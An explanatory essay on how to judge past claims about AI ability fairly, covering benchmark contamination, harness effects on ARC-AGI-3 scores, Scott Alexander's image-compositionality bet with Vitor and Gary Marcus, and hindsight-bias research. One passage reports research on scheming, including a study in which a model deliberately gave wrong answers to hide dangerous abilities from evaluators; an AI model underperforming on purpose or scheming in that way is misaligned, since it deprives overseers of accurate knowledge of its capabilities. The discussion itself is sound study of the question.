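# How to score past readings of AI behaviour fairly: hindsight, selective memory, contaminated tests and the scope of claims

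## What is a default reading of AI behaviour, and why keep score of it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. These programs run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and since about 2020 they have improved so quickly that researchers disagree about how to describe what they already do. Some explain the behaviour by simple processes, mainly patterns memorised from text. Others credit the models with real capacities, such as reasoning or planning. Both camps cite old claims that came true or failed as grounds for trusting one camp about the newest model. Whether these are good grounds depends on what people actually claimed, which is surprisingly hard to establish.

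Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, split into short fragments called tokens. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, describes this stage, called pretraining, as pushing the model's predictions to match the frequencies in the text. Further training then shapes the model to answer questions.

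To learn what a model can do, researchers run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced one of the most popular, GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Human writers wrote about 8,500 school word problems for it, and the team set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic, and the team thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. A model's score is the share of test problems on which its final answer is correct. The score doesn't show how the model reached those answers, and people disagree about that.

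### One word problem, two readings

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, six each. An inflationary reading explains the behaviour by crediting the model with the capacity that the behaviour suggests. On this reading, the model worked out that it had to count the cookies before sharing them, multiplied, and then divided. A deflationary reading explains the same answer by simpler processes and does not credit the model with that capacity. For example, a model trained on many similar exercises from the internet might produce the six by filling in a familiar template.

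The words "inflationary" and "deflationary" come from a wider debate, where they have broader meanings. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and "deflationism" for its denial. Palminteri and Pistilli (2025), in *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, reserve "inflationary" for bolder claims, such as that the models are a significant step towards general intelligence or even conscious. The cookie example doesn't depend on claims that bold, since one can believe that the model did the division without believing that it has any experiences. The best-known deflationary label, "stochastic parrot", comes from the title of a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and three co-authors.

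Researchers try to separate the two readings by altering the problem. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would wonder whether the student had memorised the questions. Results for language models are mixed. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers modified twenty mathematics problems that their model had solved and found no clear advantage for the original wording, which counts against memorisation. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Scores fell, though only negligibly for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

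An idle remark did far more damage. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the day probably matched patterns and did not reason in any formal sense. Another test, in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), removed the question from each problem and left the rest, and GPT-4o still gave the expected answer 36.61% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign of memory at work. (It is weaker evidence than it sounds, since anybody who hears that Beth is sharing cookies among 16 people can guess what comes next.)

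A defender of the inflationary reading can reply that people make mistakes like the kiwi one too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that they cannot reason. The objection that the model "only predicts the next token" doesn't help much either, because, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting the token that follows "2 + 2 =" can itself be an arithmetic task. Evidence of this sort can make one reading more plausible, but it does not always settle which is right, and in the meantime people have to interpret the behaviour somehow.

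### Claims, forecasts and defaults

An interpretive default is the reading of an AI system's behaviour that a person adopts until evidence forces them to change it. It is easy to confuse with the person's claims and forecasts, and a scorecard, which lists past claims with a verdict on each, often mixes all three.

The GSM8K paper makes both a claim and a forecast. Cobbe and colleagues claimed that even the largest language models of 2021 did poorly on their problems. That claim is about particular systems, so later results cannot make it false. The paper also forecast, by what it called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times the 175 billion in the largest model tested. The forecast assumed that each tenfold increase in size would keep adding the same number of percentage points, and that developers would go on fine-tuning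 ever larger models in the same way on the same training set. The paper's main proposal was instead to train a separate program to check candidate solutions, which gave roughly the same gain as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

If a much smaller model passes 80% some years later by another method, the claim about 2021 still stands. The forecast looks absurd as a bare number, but with its condition included it has not been tested. Anyone who summarises the whole paper as "said models couldn't do maths" has marked it wrong for a claim it does not contain.

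A default differs from both because it is a policy for unclear cases and is not itself true or false. The presumption of innocence is another such policy. A court that acquits a guilty man is mistaken about him, but that does not make the presumption false. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) favour a deflationary default. They invoke a principle of parsimony, under which researchers should not explain behaviour by complex cognitive processes where a simpler explanation is available. Grzankowski and colleagues, by contrast, hold that ascribing a mind is an appropriate first response to something that appears to have one, unless there is special reason to think the appearance misleading. They would limit this to undemanding states such as beliefs and ask for more caution about consciousness.

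One can defend a default by its usefulness alone. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that we attribute understanding to other people, whose mental states we cannot observe, because doing so lets us predict what they will do while ignoring the underlying mechanics. Such a default can serve its holder well or badly, and it can survive any number of individual errors, so neither a single surprising success nor a single silly blunder refutes the deflationary or the inflationary default. Both allow for exceptions, but they differ in who has to produce the evidence.

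### The parts of a claim

Claims are easier to score if they are complete. A complete claim names a system, a capacity, a threshold, the test conditions and a date. In conversation, people usually leave out two or three of these, and the verdict can depend on the missing ones.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 provide an example. This benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, and the model has to find out how they work. A layer of software, the harness, passes information to the model and sends its moves back to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. This harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state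 between requests and condenses long conversations. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a report by the technology news site TNW. Each row below changes one part of the claim in the row above.

| Claim about ARC-AGI-3 | Part changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol scores at least 60% with the Standard harness | (starting point) | False (7.8%) |
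| GPT-6 Astra scores at least 60% with the Standard harness | System | True (62.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra scores at least 80% with the Standard harness | Threshold | False (62.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra scores at least 80% with the Provider Adapter | Test conditions | True (99.9%) |

Press coverage spread the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. Those scores came from different systems in different harnesses, so comparing them cannot show how much either the system or the harness contributed. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had printed the two figures without that caveat. The harness mattered a good deal. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, about 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

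A harness is part of elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. The failures in the official set-up therefore did not show that no model could solve the game.

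Even when everybody agrees on the test, the choice of threshold can change the answer. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figure for that model, which has since been overtaken, as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80% it was 27 minutes. Whether Opus 4.5 could do an hour-long task therefore depends on the success rate required.

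The date matters most for claims that name no system, since "the best models" are different models a few months later. It can also matter for a named model, because testers revise their tests. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

The capacity is the part people word most loosely. A benchmark can test the claim that a model "solves grade-school word problems", but whether it "reasons" depends on the definition. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, so by that standard a correct answer to a problem the model has seen before doesn't show reasoning. ARC Prize credited Astra with turning unfamiliar environments into "compact symbolic world models", an inflationary description that the score alone could not establish. Summerfield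 and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model that deceives when researchers instruct it to has shown the capability, but this doesn't establish how often it would deceive unprompted.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, proposed a rule that would fill many of these gaps for reports of failure. Under it, authors should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately asked for less in reports of success, reasoning that developers take care to repeat successes with each new generation of models but nobody takes the same care with failures.

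### Why anyone keeps a record

People keep score of default readings because a good record looks like a reason to trust the same default in the next unclear case, and some of those cases are more serious than the cookie problem. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine research on scheming, which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In one study, experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to questions when the correct answers might provide dangerous information, and the model complied. This can be read as evidence that models are able to hide their abilities from evaluators or, as Summerfield and colleagues note, as evidence that models tend to follow instructions.

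A mistake in either direction would do harm. If models scheme and researchers explain it away, they miss the warning. If researchers report scheming that isn't there, governments may act on a false alarm and be slower to believe the next one. Bowman saw a similar danger in understating what the best systems can do. An operator who sees a harmful system work every day will stop listening to researchers who insist that it does not understand language, even when they are right about the harm.

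Each side can support its default with a real episode from the past. Summerfield and colleagues recall the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Bowman supports the opposite default with an example in which researchers went on citing failures from 2017 as if they described the much better systems of 2021.

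Records of this kind go wrong in several ways. People who know an outcome overrate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias). They remember the claims that came true better than the ones that failed, and lose track of how many there were. A later model may pass an old test because its training data contained the test items or close copies, which is called contamination. Readers stretch a claim beyond its scope when they apply what was said about one year's models to successors that developers may have built quite differently. Judges often choose the resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether a claim came true, after seeing the result.

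## What settles whether a reading was right?

A bet ought to prevent the last of these mistakes, because both sides have to agree on the resolution criterion before either knows the result. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made such a bet about AI image generators with a commenter known as Vitor. Three years later Vitor conceded that he had lost, but he kept most of the opinion that had led him to bet. Alexander's best-known critic congratulated him on winning but told him that his conclusion did not follow.

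### The terms of the bet

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written prompts, and Alexander noticed that it muddled scenes with several parts. When he requested a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, it drew most of the objects but didn't arrange them as he had described. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole as the sentence specifies.

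Alexander and Vitor agreed that DALL-E 2 was bad at this, but disagreed about how fundamental the problem was. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of it, perhaps after a few months of research. Vitor thought the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building a general AI.

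Alexander gave his reasons in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, had published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander tried nine of them on a newer model, an advanced version of GPT-3, and counted five to seven right answers. He expected image generators to improve in the same way, but admitted that he was only extrapolating from a few past cases.

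Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the two men would take the best image generator of the day, with Alexander choosing which one that was, and have it draw five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
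- an astronaut in space, as a 3D render, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral, in pixel art, holding a red basketball

The generator would produce ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if at least one image was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the prompts. If the two bettors disagreed, the essayist Gwern would judge.

These terms specify the claim almost completely. The judge has to decide only whether a given picture is correct in every detail.

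### Three years of verdicts

| Date | Image generator | Who counted | Prompts passed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Alexander | 3, later withdrawn |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Ten hired raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | Five hired raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | The person who ran it | 4 |
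| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Alexander first counted three passed prompts in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Parti, another Google generator, had passed two prompts and then drawn a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, one too late. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Alexander acknowledged that the robots were not in the original bet, and he made allowances for the robot farmer, which had a little hat. In 2025 he recalled that he and Vitor had agreed on the robots, but Vitor denied it in the comments on Astral Codex Ten.

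Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI models, then had ten raters judge the same pictures. Nine of them accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five over the llama, since some of them took the supposed bell for a globe, and one wasn't sure that it was even attached to the animal. Nobody thought that the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. (Surge AI's report put the stake at $3,000, thirty times the sum in Alexander's account.)

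Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures. None of the published guesses mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, lipstick on the fox or a factory as the cat's setting, so a judge who required that a stranger be able to recover the scene from the picture would probably have passed none of them. The same set of pictures could score three, one or zero, depending on whether the judge hoped to see the scene, checked for it or had not been told about it.

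Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that in January 2024 raters passed nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures but two of its ten farmer pictures, mostly because the basketballs in the others were too orange. The astronaut prompt came close to passing. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut was holding the fox, but people who described the picture without seeing the prompt took the red thing at its mouth for a tongue or a cherry rather than lipstick.

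Forecasters had expected a model to win. On Metaculus, 85 forecasters answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, which opened in December 2022, and together they put the probability at 90%. Alexander gives a figure of 62% for prediction markets, where users were furious at the ruling. One miss doesn't discredit a 90% forecast, since such forecasts should miss one time in ten. But the question was whether a model would win to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen of Surge AI, so forecasters had to predict Chen's judgment as well as the models' performance, and his company had shown how strict it was three months before the question opened.

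Imagen 3 might have settled the bet in December 2024. The person who ran the prompts generated only four images for each and passed every scene except the raven. Alexander counted three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Either count was enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and decided to let the bet continue.

On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o. By Alexander's account, it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, though Surge AI's raters had marked down balls like that one. Some readers of the blog objected to other details, and one would have failed the stained glass because the dark lines between the panes did not join up. These objections could not change the result, since Alexander needed only three correct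 scenes.

### What a win required

Marcus (2022) thought from the start that the terms were too easy, complaining in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question.

Allowing ten tries per prompt made the bet much easier to win. Suppose that each image is correct with the same probability *p*, whatever the prompt and however the other images turn out. The chance that at least one image in ten is correct is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. If *p* is 1/15, this chance is about one half, so the generator would pass at least three prompts out of five, and win the bet, about half the time. A generator that got four images in five wrong would win about 99% of the time, though neither generator could be said to have mastered compositionality.

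So Alexander's win is weak evidence about the capacity, and the pictures that won it for him are much better evidence. A generator that was right half the time would get all five scenes right at the first try only once in 32 attempts. GPT-4o was probably right more than half the time, at least on prompts of this length and difficulty, unless these prompts, which had been public for three years, were in its training data. A scorecard that records only "Alexander won" leaves out this information.

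Marcus also objected that Alexander had tried several generators in 2022 and reported the best of them. This is a fair criticism of what the result showed about Imagen, since a generator can come top of a small test by luck. It fails as a criticism of the bet, which was about the best generator available, because finding the best one requires trying several.

Marcus wanted a proper benchmark and proposed Winoground, which has 1,600 items. A model is given two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and has to match them up. People scored about 90%, and none of the models tested did much better than chance. Winoground is a far better sample than five prompts, but it tests matching captions to pictures, and Alexander and Vitor had bet on drawing. Alexander conceded that Marcus had a point about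 how sure anyone should be after five examples.

### Won, but not mastered

In July 2025, the day after Alexander's second victory post, Marcus replied with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms and that the field had made some progress. But he accused Alexander of defending the modest claim that generators could now handle certain prompts, then acting as if he had established the much bolder claim that they had "mastered" compositionality.

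Marcus supported this with new prompts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. On the first attempt, the man had both arms, the bear had only two heads and the bicycle still had a wheel. Marcus said he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures. He also granted that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

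Marcus was right to object to the word "master" but somewhat unfair to Alexander's post. Alexander opened it by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", which the bet's terms did not require. But he had written in 2022 that he did not want to claim full mastery for Imagen, and the 2025 post included a failure. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and it did not get the scene quite right.

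The two men would still disagree if the word had never appeared. Alexander accepts that image generators match patterns, but he thinks people do too, and that we call it understanding when a system matches patterns as deep as the ones people match. He therefore takes GPT-4o's success as a step towards understanding and its failure with the fox as a sign that it has further to go. Marcus thinks success on publicly circulated prompts is weak evidence of the general ability, and that quick failures on new prompts suggest the ability is missing. Each can accept every one of the pictures and keep his reading, so no number of correct pictures would have settled the disagreement.

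Vitor conceded promptly on the blog. He said he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and that the bet's terms had pointed in the right direction but used examples that were a bit too easy. He does not hold the "stochastic parrot" view, although Alexander's post groups the objections to his forecast under that label. He still thinks compositionality is one of the main struggles of current systems and that a true solution is far off. In 2022 he had already written that nobody should take such a bet as a scientific test. He saw it as a way to make an intuition precise enough to be wrong.

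Vitor also said he would have won if the term had been two years. He is right, since DALL-E 3 was credited with only two of the five prompts in the most recent ruling before June 2024. With a term of two and a half years, Alexander would have won by his own count of Imagen 3's results. The winner therefore depended on the deadline, which the two had picked for convenience and not because of either man's view of what the generators lacked.

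The date helped Alexander in another way. In *My Bet* he had predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would bring out a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically no different, which would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 came out on time but solved only two of them, so this forecast, which named a system and a rough deadline, failed. Alexander's score for June 2022 therefore ranges from full marks, if only the bet counts, to zero, if only this forecast does.

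The bet still refuted the claim that drawing these scenes requires a general AI. GPT-4o drew them, so anyone who held that view in 2022 has to give it up or call GPT-4o a general AI, which neither Vitor nor Marcus does.

### Could a generator ever meet Marcus's standard?

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet with "more steel" in it. He predicted that counterexamples clear even to a teenager would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models. He added that they would be much harder to find with a truly general AI.

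This is closer to what people mean by mastery than five fixed prompts are, since someone who has mastered a language can still cope when the examiner changes the sentence. It also avoids a weakness of the old test, because nobody can prepare a generator for prompts that a critic has yet to invent, and it makes a prediction with a date that could turn out false.

The word "easy" leaves room for dispute. Marcus found his half a dozen failures in under an hour. If it takes him an afternoon in December 2027, he and his opponent will both claim to have won. The critic also gets unlimited attempts, chooses each prompt in light of the last failure, and needs to find only a few failures. People would fail some of the prompts in a search like that too. As readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, many people cannot draw a bicycle correctly from memory, and nobody could follow a prompt of 10,000 words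 without a mistake.

The standard could still be met, but it needs a few numbers. An outsider could be given one hour and a limit on the length of each prompt, and competent human artists could attempt the same prompts. The generator would pass if judges who didn't know who made which pictures found no more errors in its work than in the artists'. Marcus might reject some of these details, but a test like this would have a definite answer on the last day of 2027. Even if his prediction came true, that wouldn't show he was right about the cause, because generators might go on failing only because companies saw no profit in making them draw three-headed bears.

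Alexander would say that the threshold has moved again. In *My Bet* he describes a cycle in which critics say some task needs true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critics find a slightly harder one. He has a point. In 2022 Marcus complained about stacks of coloured blocks and a horse riding an astronaut. In July 2025 a reader tried lightly altered versions of both, with a cowboy in place of the astronaut, and ChatGPT drew them. It still made many mistakes with a more recent example of Marcus's, a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3:20.

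Whether a critic may switch examples like this depends on what he first claimed. If he said that no pattern-matcher could ever draw the horse on top, he was wrong, and the watch example doesn't change that. If he offered the horse as a symptom of something missing, a new symptom supports his claim as well as the old one did. Alexander accepts this when he imagines repairing one silly habit of a primitive chatbot and grants that a critic could still justifiably deny that it had anything like human intelligence.

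Believers also move the threshold for success. GPT-2 had failed the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" by completing it with "Spanish", and GPT-3 gave the same answer. Alexander argued that this was sensible, because no American boasts to another of speaking fluent English, and he then reworded the prompt as a reasoning problem and got "English". His argument is good, but he made it after seeing the answer. He scored GPT-3 at "between five and seven" out of nine because he couldn't decide whether to credit two answers, including this one.

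There seems to be no published rerun of the bet's prompts, or of Marcus's stage, on 2026's image generators. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) gave OpenAI's new generator 9.8 out of 10 for following prompts, over 34 test cases and four reviewers, but found it weak on crowd scenes and pixel-exact layouts. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs. Nano Banana* compared it with a Google rival on seven new prompts and treated the question of whether a generator can draw a hand as settled. The testers chose their own tasks, so a high score doesn't show that someone who spent an hour looking for failures would find none. Crowd scenes are the sort of place where Marcus would look, and his prediction has more than a year to run.

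### Clear and narrow, or faithful and vague

Alexander and Vitor wrote a criterion that almost anyone could apply, but it covered only a small part of their disagreement. A bet can instead use a broader criterion that relies on someone's judgment. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI tools would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt offered odds of three to one and would judge the papers' quality himself.

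This criterion is very close to the capacity it tests. If a machine can write papers as good as the best of the year, it can do first-rate mathematics, whatever one thinks is going on inside. But Litt decides what "comparable" means, and outsiders can't check his decision the way they can count bells on llamas. This looks unfair to Besiroglu, because Litt is the sceptic and also judges the outcome. Yet Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying that he now expects to lose. A judge who rules against his own interest is easy to believe. If he had instead announced in 2030 that the papers were not quite good enough, the dispute would have started again.

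Alexander declared victory too early in 2022. He counted the prompts himself, in his own favour, and published the result to a large readership without asking Vitor. Vitor later wrote that he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over and was too dazed to push back properly. The count stood until a company with paid raters reversed it. Gwern had been available as judge all along, but the terms called for Gwern only if the two men disagreed, and social pressure made it hard for Vitor, the less famous of the two, to disagree.

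A third arrangement leaves the decision to people with no money on the result. In a later bet, about the origin of COVID-19, Alexander and his opponents agreed to go by polls of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* explains that he kept the terms secret for two years to avoid biasing the resolution, and that he won $250,000. But the polls measured what forecasters believed about the virus, so a supporter of the losing theory can pay up and go on believing it, much as Vitor did.

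For the image bet, readers of the blog suggested an easy improvement. The two sides would agree on ten prompts of equal difficulty, publish five so everyone could follow progress, and have Gwern hold the other five until the final test. Anyone could still apply the criterion, and training on the published prompts would help a generator little. This would have better tested whether GPT-4o could draw scenes with three or four parts, but Alexander and Marcus would still disagree about what it means when a generator can manage four parts and not eight.

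## How does knowing the outcome change the way old claims are judged?

Alexander and Vitor wrote down what would count as a win before anyone could know the outcome. Few people who make claims about language models do this, so a scorer usually has to work out what an old essay or interview meant and judge how sensible it was, already knowing how things turned out.

Knowing the outcome is essential for deciding whether a forecast came true, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the forecast was reasonable at the time, and often makes that harder to judge. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a patient who sues her doctor for missing a tumour in an X-ray. Another doctor, who has a more recent X-ray in which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first doctor should have seen it in the old one. The first doctor did miss a tumour, but to find out whether that was careless,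 the court would have to show the old X-ray to somebody who hadn't seen the new one.

### The war with the Gurkas

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that he expected them not to know. In 1814 the British in India set out to stop raids by the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four were told something false.

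| Outcome | Average probability, outcome unknown | Average probability from the group that read it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed that an outcome had happened thought it more likely than students who had not been told an outcome. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, and both true and false outcomes produced it. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds.

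Knowing the outcome also changed which evidence seemed important. The passage mentioned that the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had. Someone rereading a sceptical essay from 2021 may similarly treat the sentences that later events contradicted as its main argument and the rest as minor details.

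Some of this could be ordinary learning. As Fischhoff pointed out, you learn something about the Gurkas from their victory, and nobody can say what the true probability of a single war's outcome was. His next two experiments largely avoid the problem. In the first, he asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. In the second, he asked others to guess the answers of students who did not know it. He could compare both sets of answers with those of students who had not been told the outcome. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability students gave it by 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second, only slightly less than when he had let students use what they knew.

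Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their numbers as accurately as they could. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Too many of the events they had originally thought extremely unlikely or impossible did happen, but the remembered forecasts contained almost no such surprises. A forecaster who relies on memory can therefore honestly report a better record than she has. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free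 past portending a surprise-full future".

Hindsight also affects how people judge scientific results. In an experiment that Paul Slovic and Fischhoff published in 1977, people read about the design of a study. Those who also saw its result thought that result more likely to recur than did people who had seen only the design.

### A modest effect that does not cancel out

Two meta-analyses roughly agree on the size of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a *d* of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. Here *d* is the difference between the average answers of people who know the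 outcome and people who don't, divided by the spread of individual answers. A correlation of .17 corresponds to a *d* of about .35. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of .39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Recent attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome and got a *d* of .60 with 890 participants. Their repeat of the 1977 experiment gave .40 with 608. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 study concluded that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly. The entry gives no sample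 sizes for the failures, so it is unclear whether they were large enough to detect the effect. A study needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of .4. The effect is probably real, but .60 is likely somewhat high.

Hindsight bias has little effect on a single verdict. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that it would change nobody's decision in some conditions, and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others. It matters more in a scorecard of many claims, because the errors all favour whoever's forecast matched the outcome. A merely careless scorer would be too harsh on some claims and too kind on others.

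Suppose the evidence available in 2021 supported a 25% chance that a language model would manage a certain task by 2026, and one did. The odds in 2021 were one to three. If knowing the outcome doubles them, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, the scorer will think they were two to three, or 40%. A sceptic who said 25% at the time judged the evidence correctly but will now seem to have been 15 points too low. An enthusiast who said 60% was 35 points too high but will seem to have been only 20 points too high. If every model had failed the task, the same effect would halve the odds of success, so the chance in 2021 would look like 14% and the enthusiast would seem to have been 46 points too high.

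The doubling is only an illustration. Participants in the experiments above did not score claims about AI, and Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller bias for real events and case histories than for factual questions from an almanac.

### I said it, it had to happen, I knew it

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels: memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. They acknowledge that the evidence for separating the levels is still sparse, but each would distort a scorecard in a different way.

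The Nixon result is an example of memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), which makes even people who are trying to be honest unreliable about what they thought in 2021. Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment in which participants watched an event unfold, updating their estimate of how it would end, and afterwards tried to reproduce those estimates. They remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite well, but placed all of it too early. In the same way, someone who became convinced in 2023 that language models could reason might remember being convinced in 2021, and wonder why the sceptics of that year were so slow.

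Hindsight may change how people remember a claim even if they never learn how that claim turned out. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* cites a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, whose participants misremembered their earlier judgments of some objects after learning the facts about other objects in the same domain. If this carries over to claims about AI, knowing that language models improved quickly could distort a person's memory of a claim whose outcome they never looked up.

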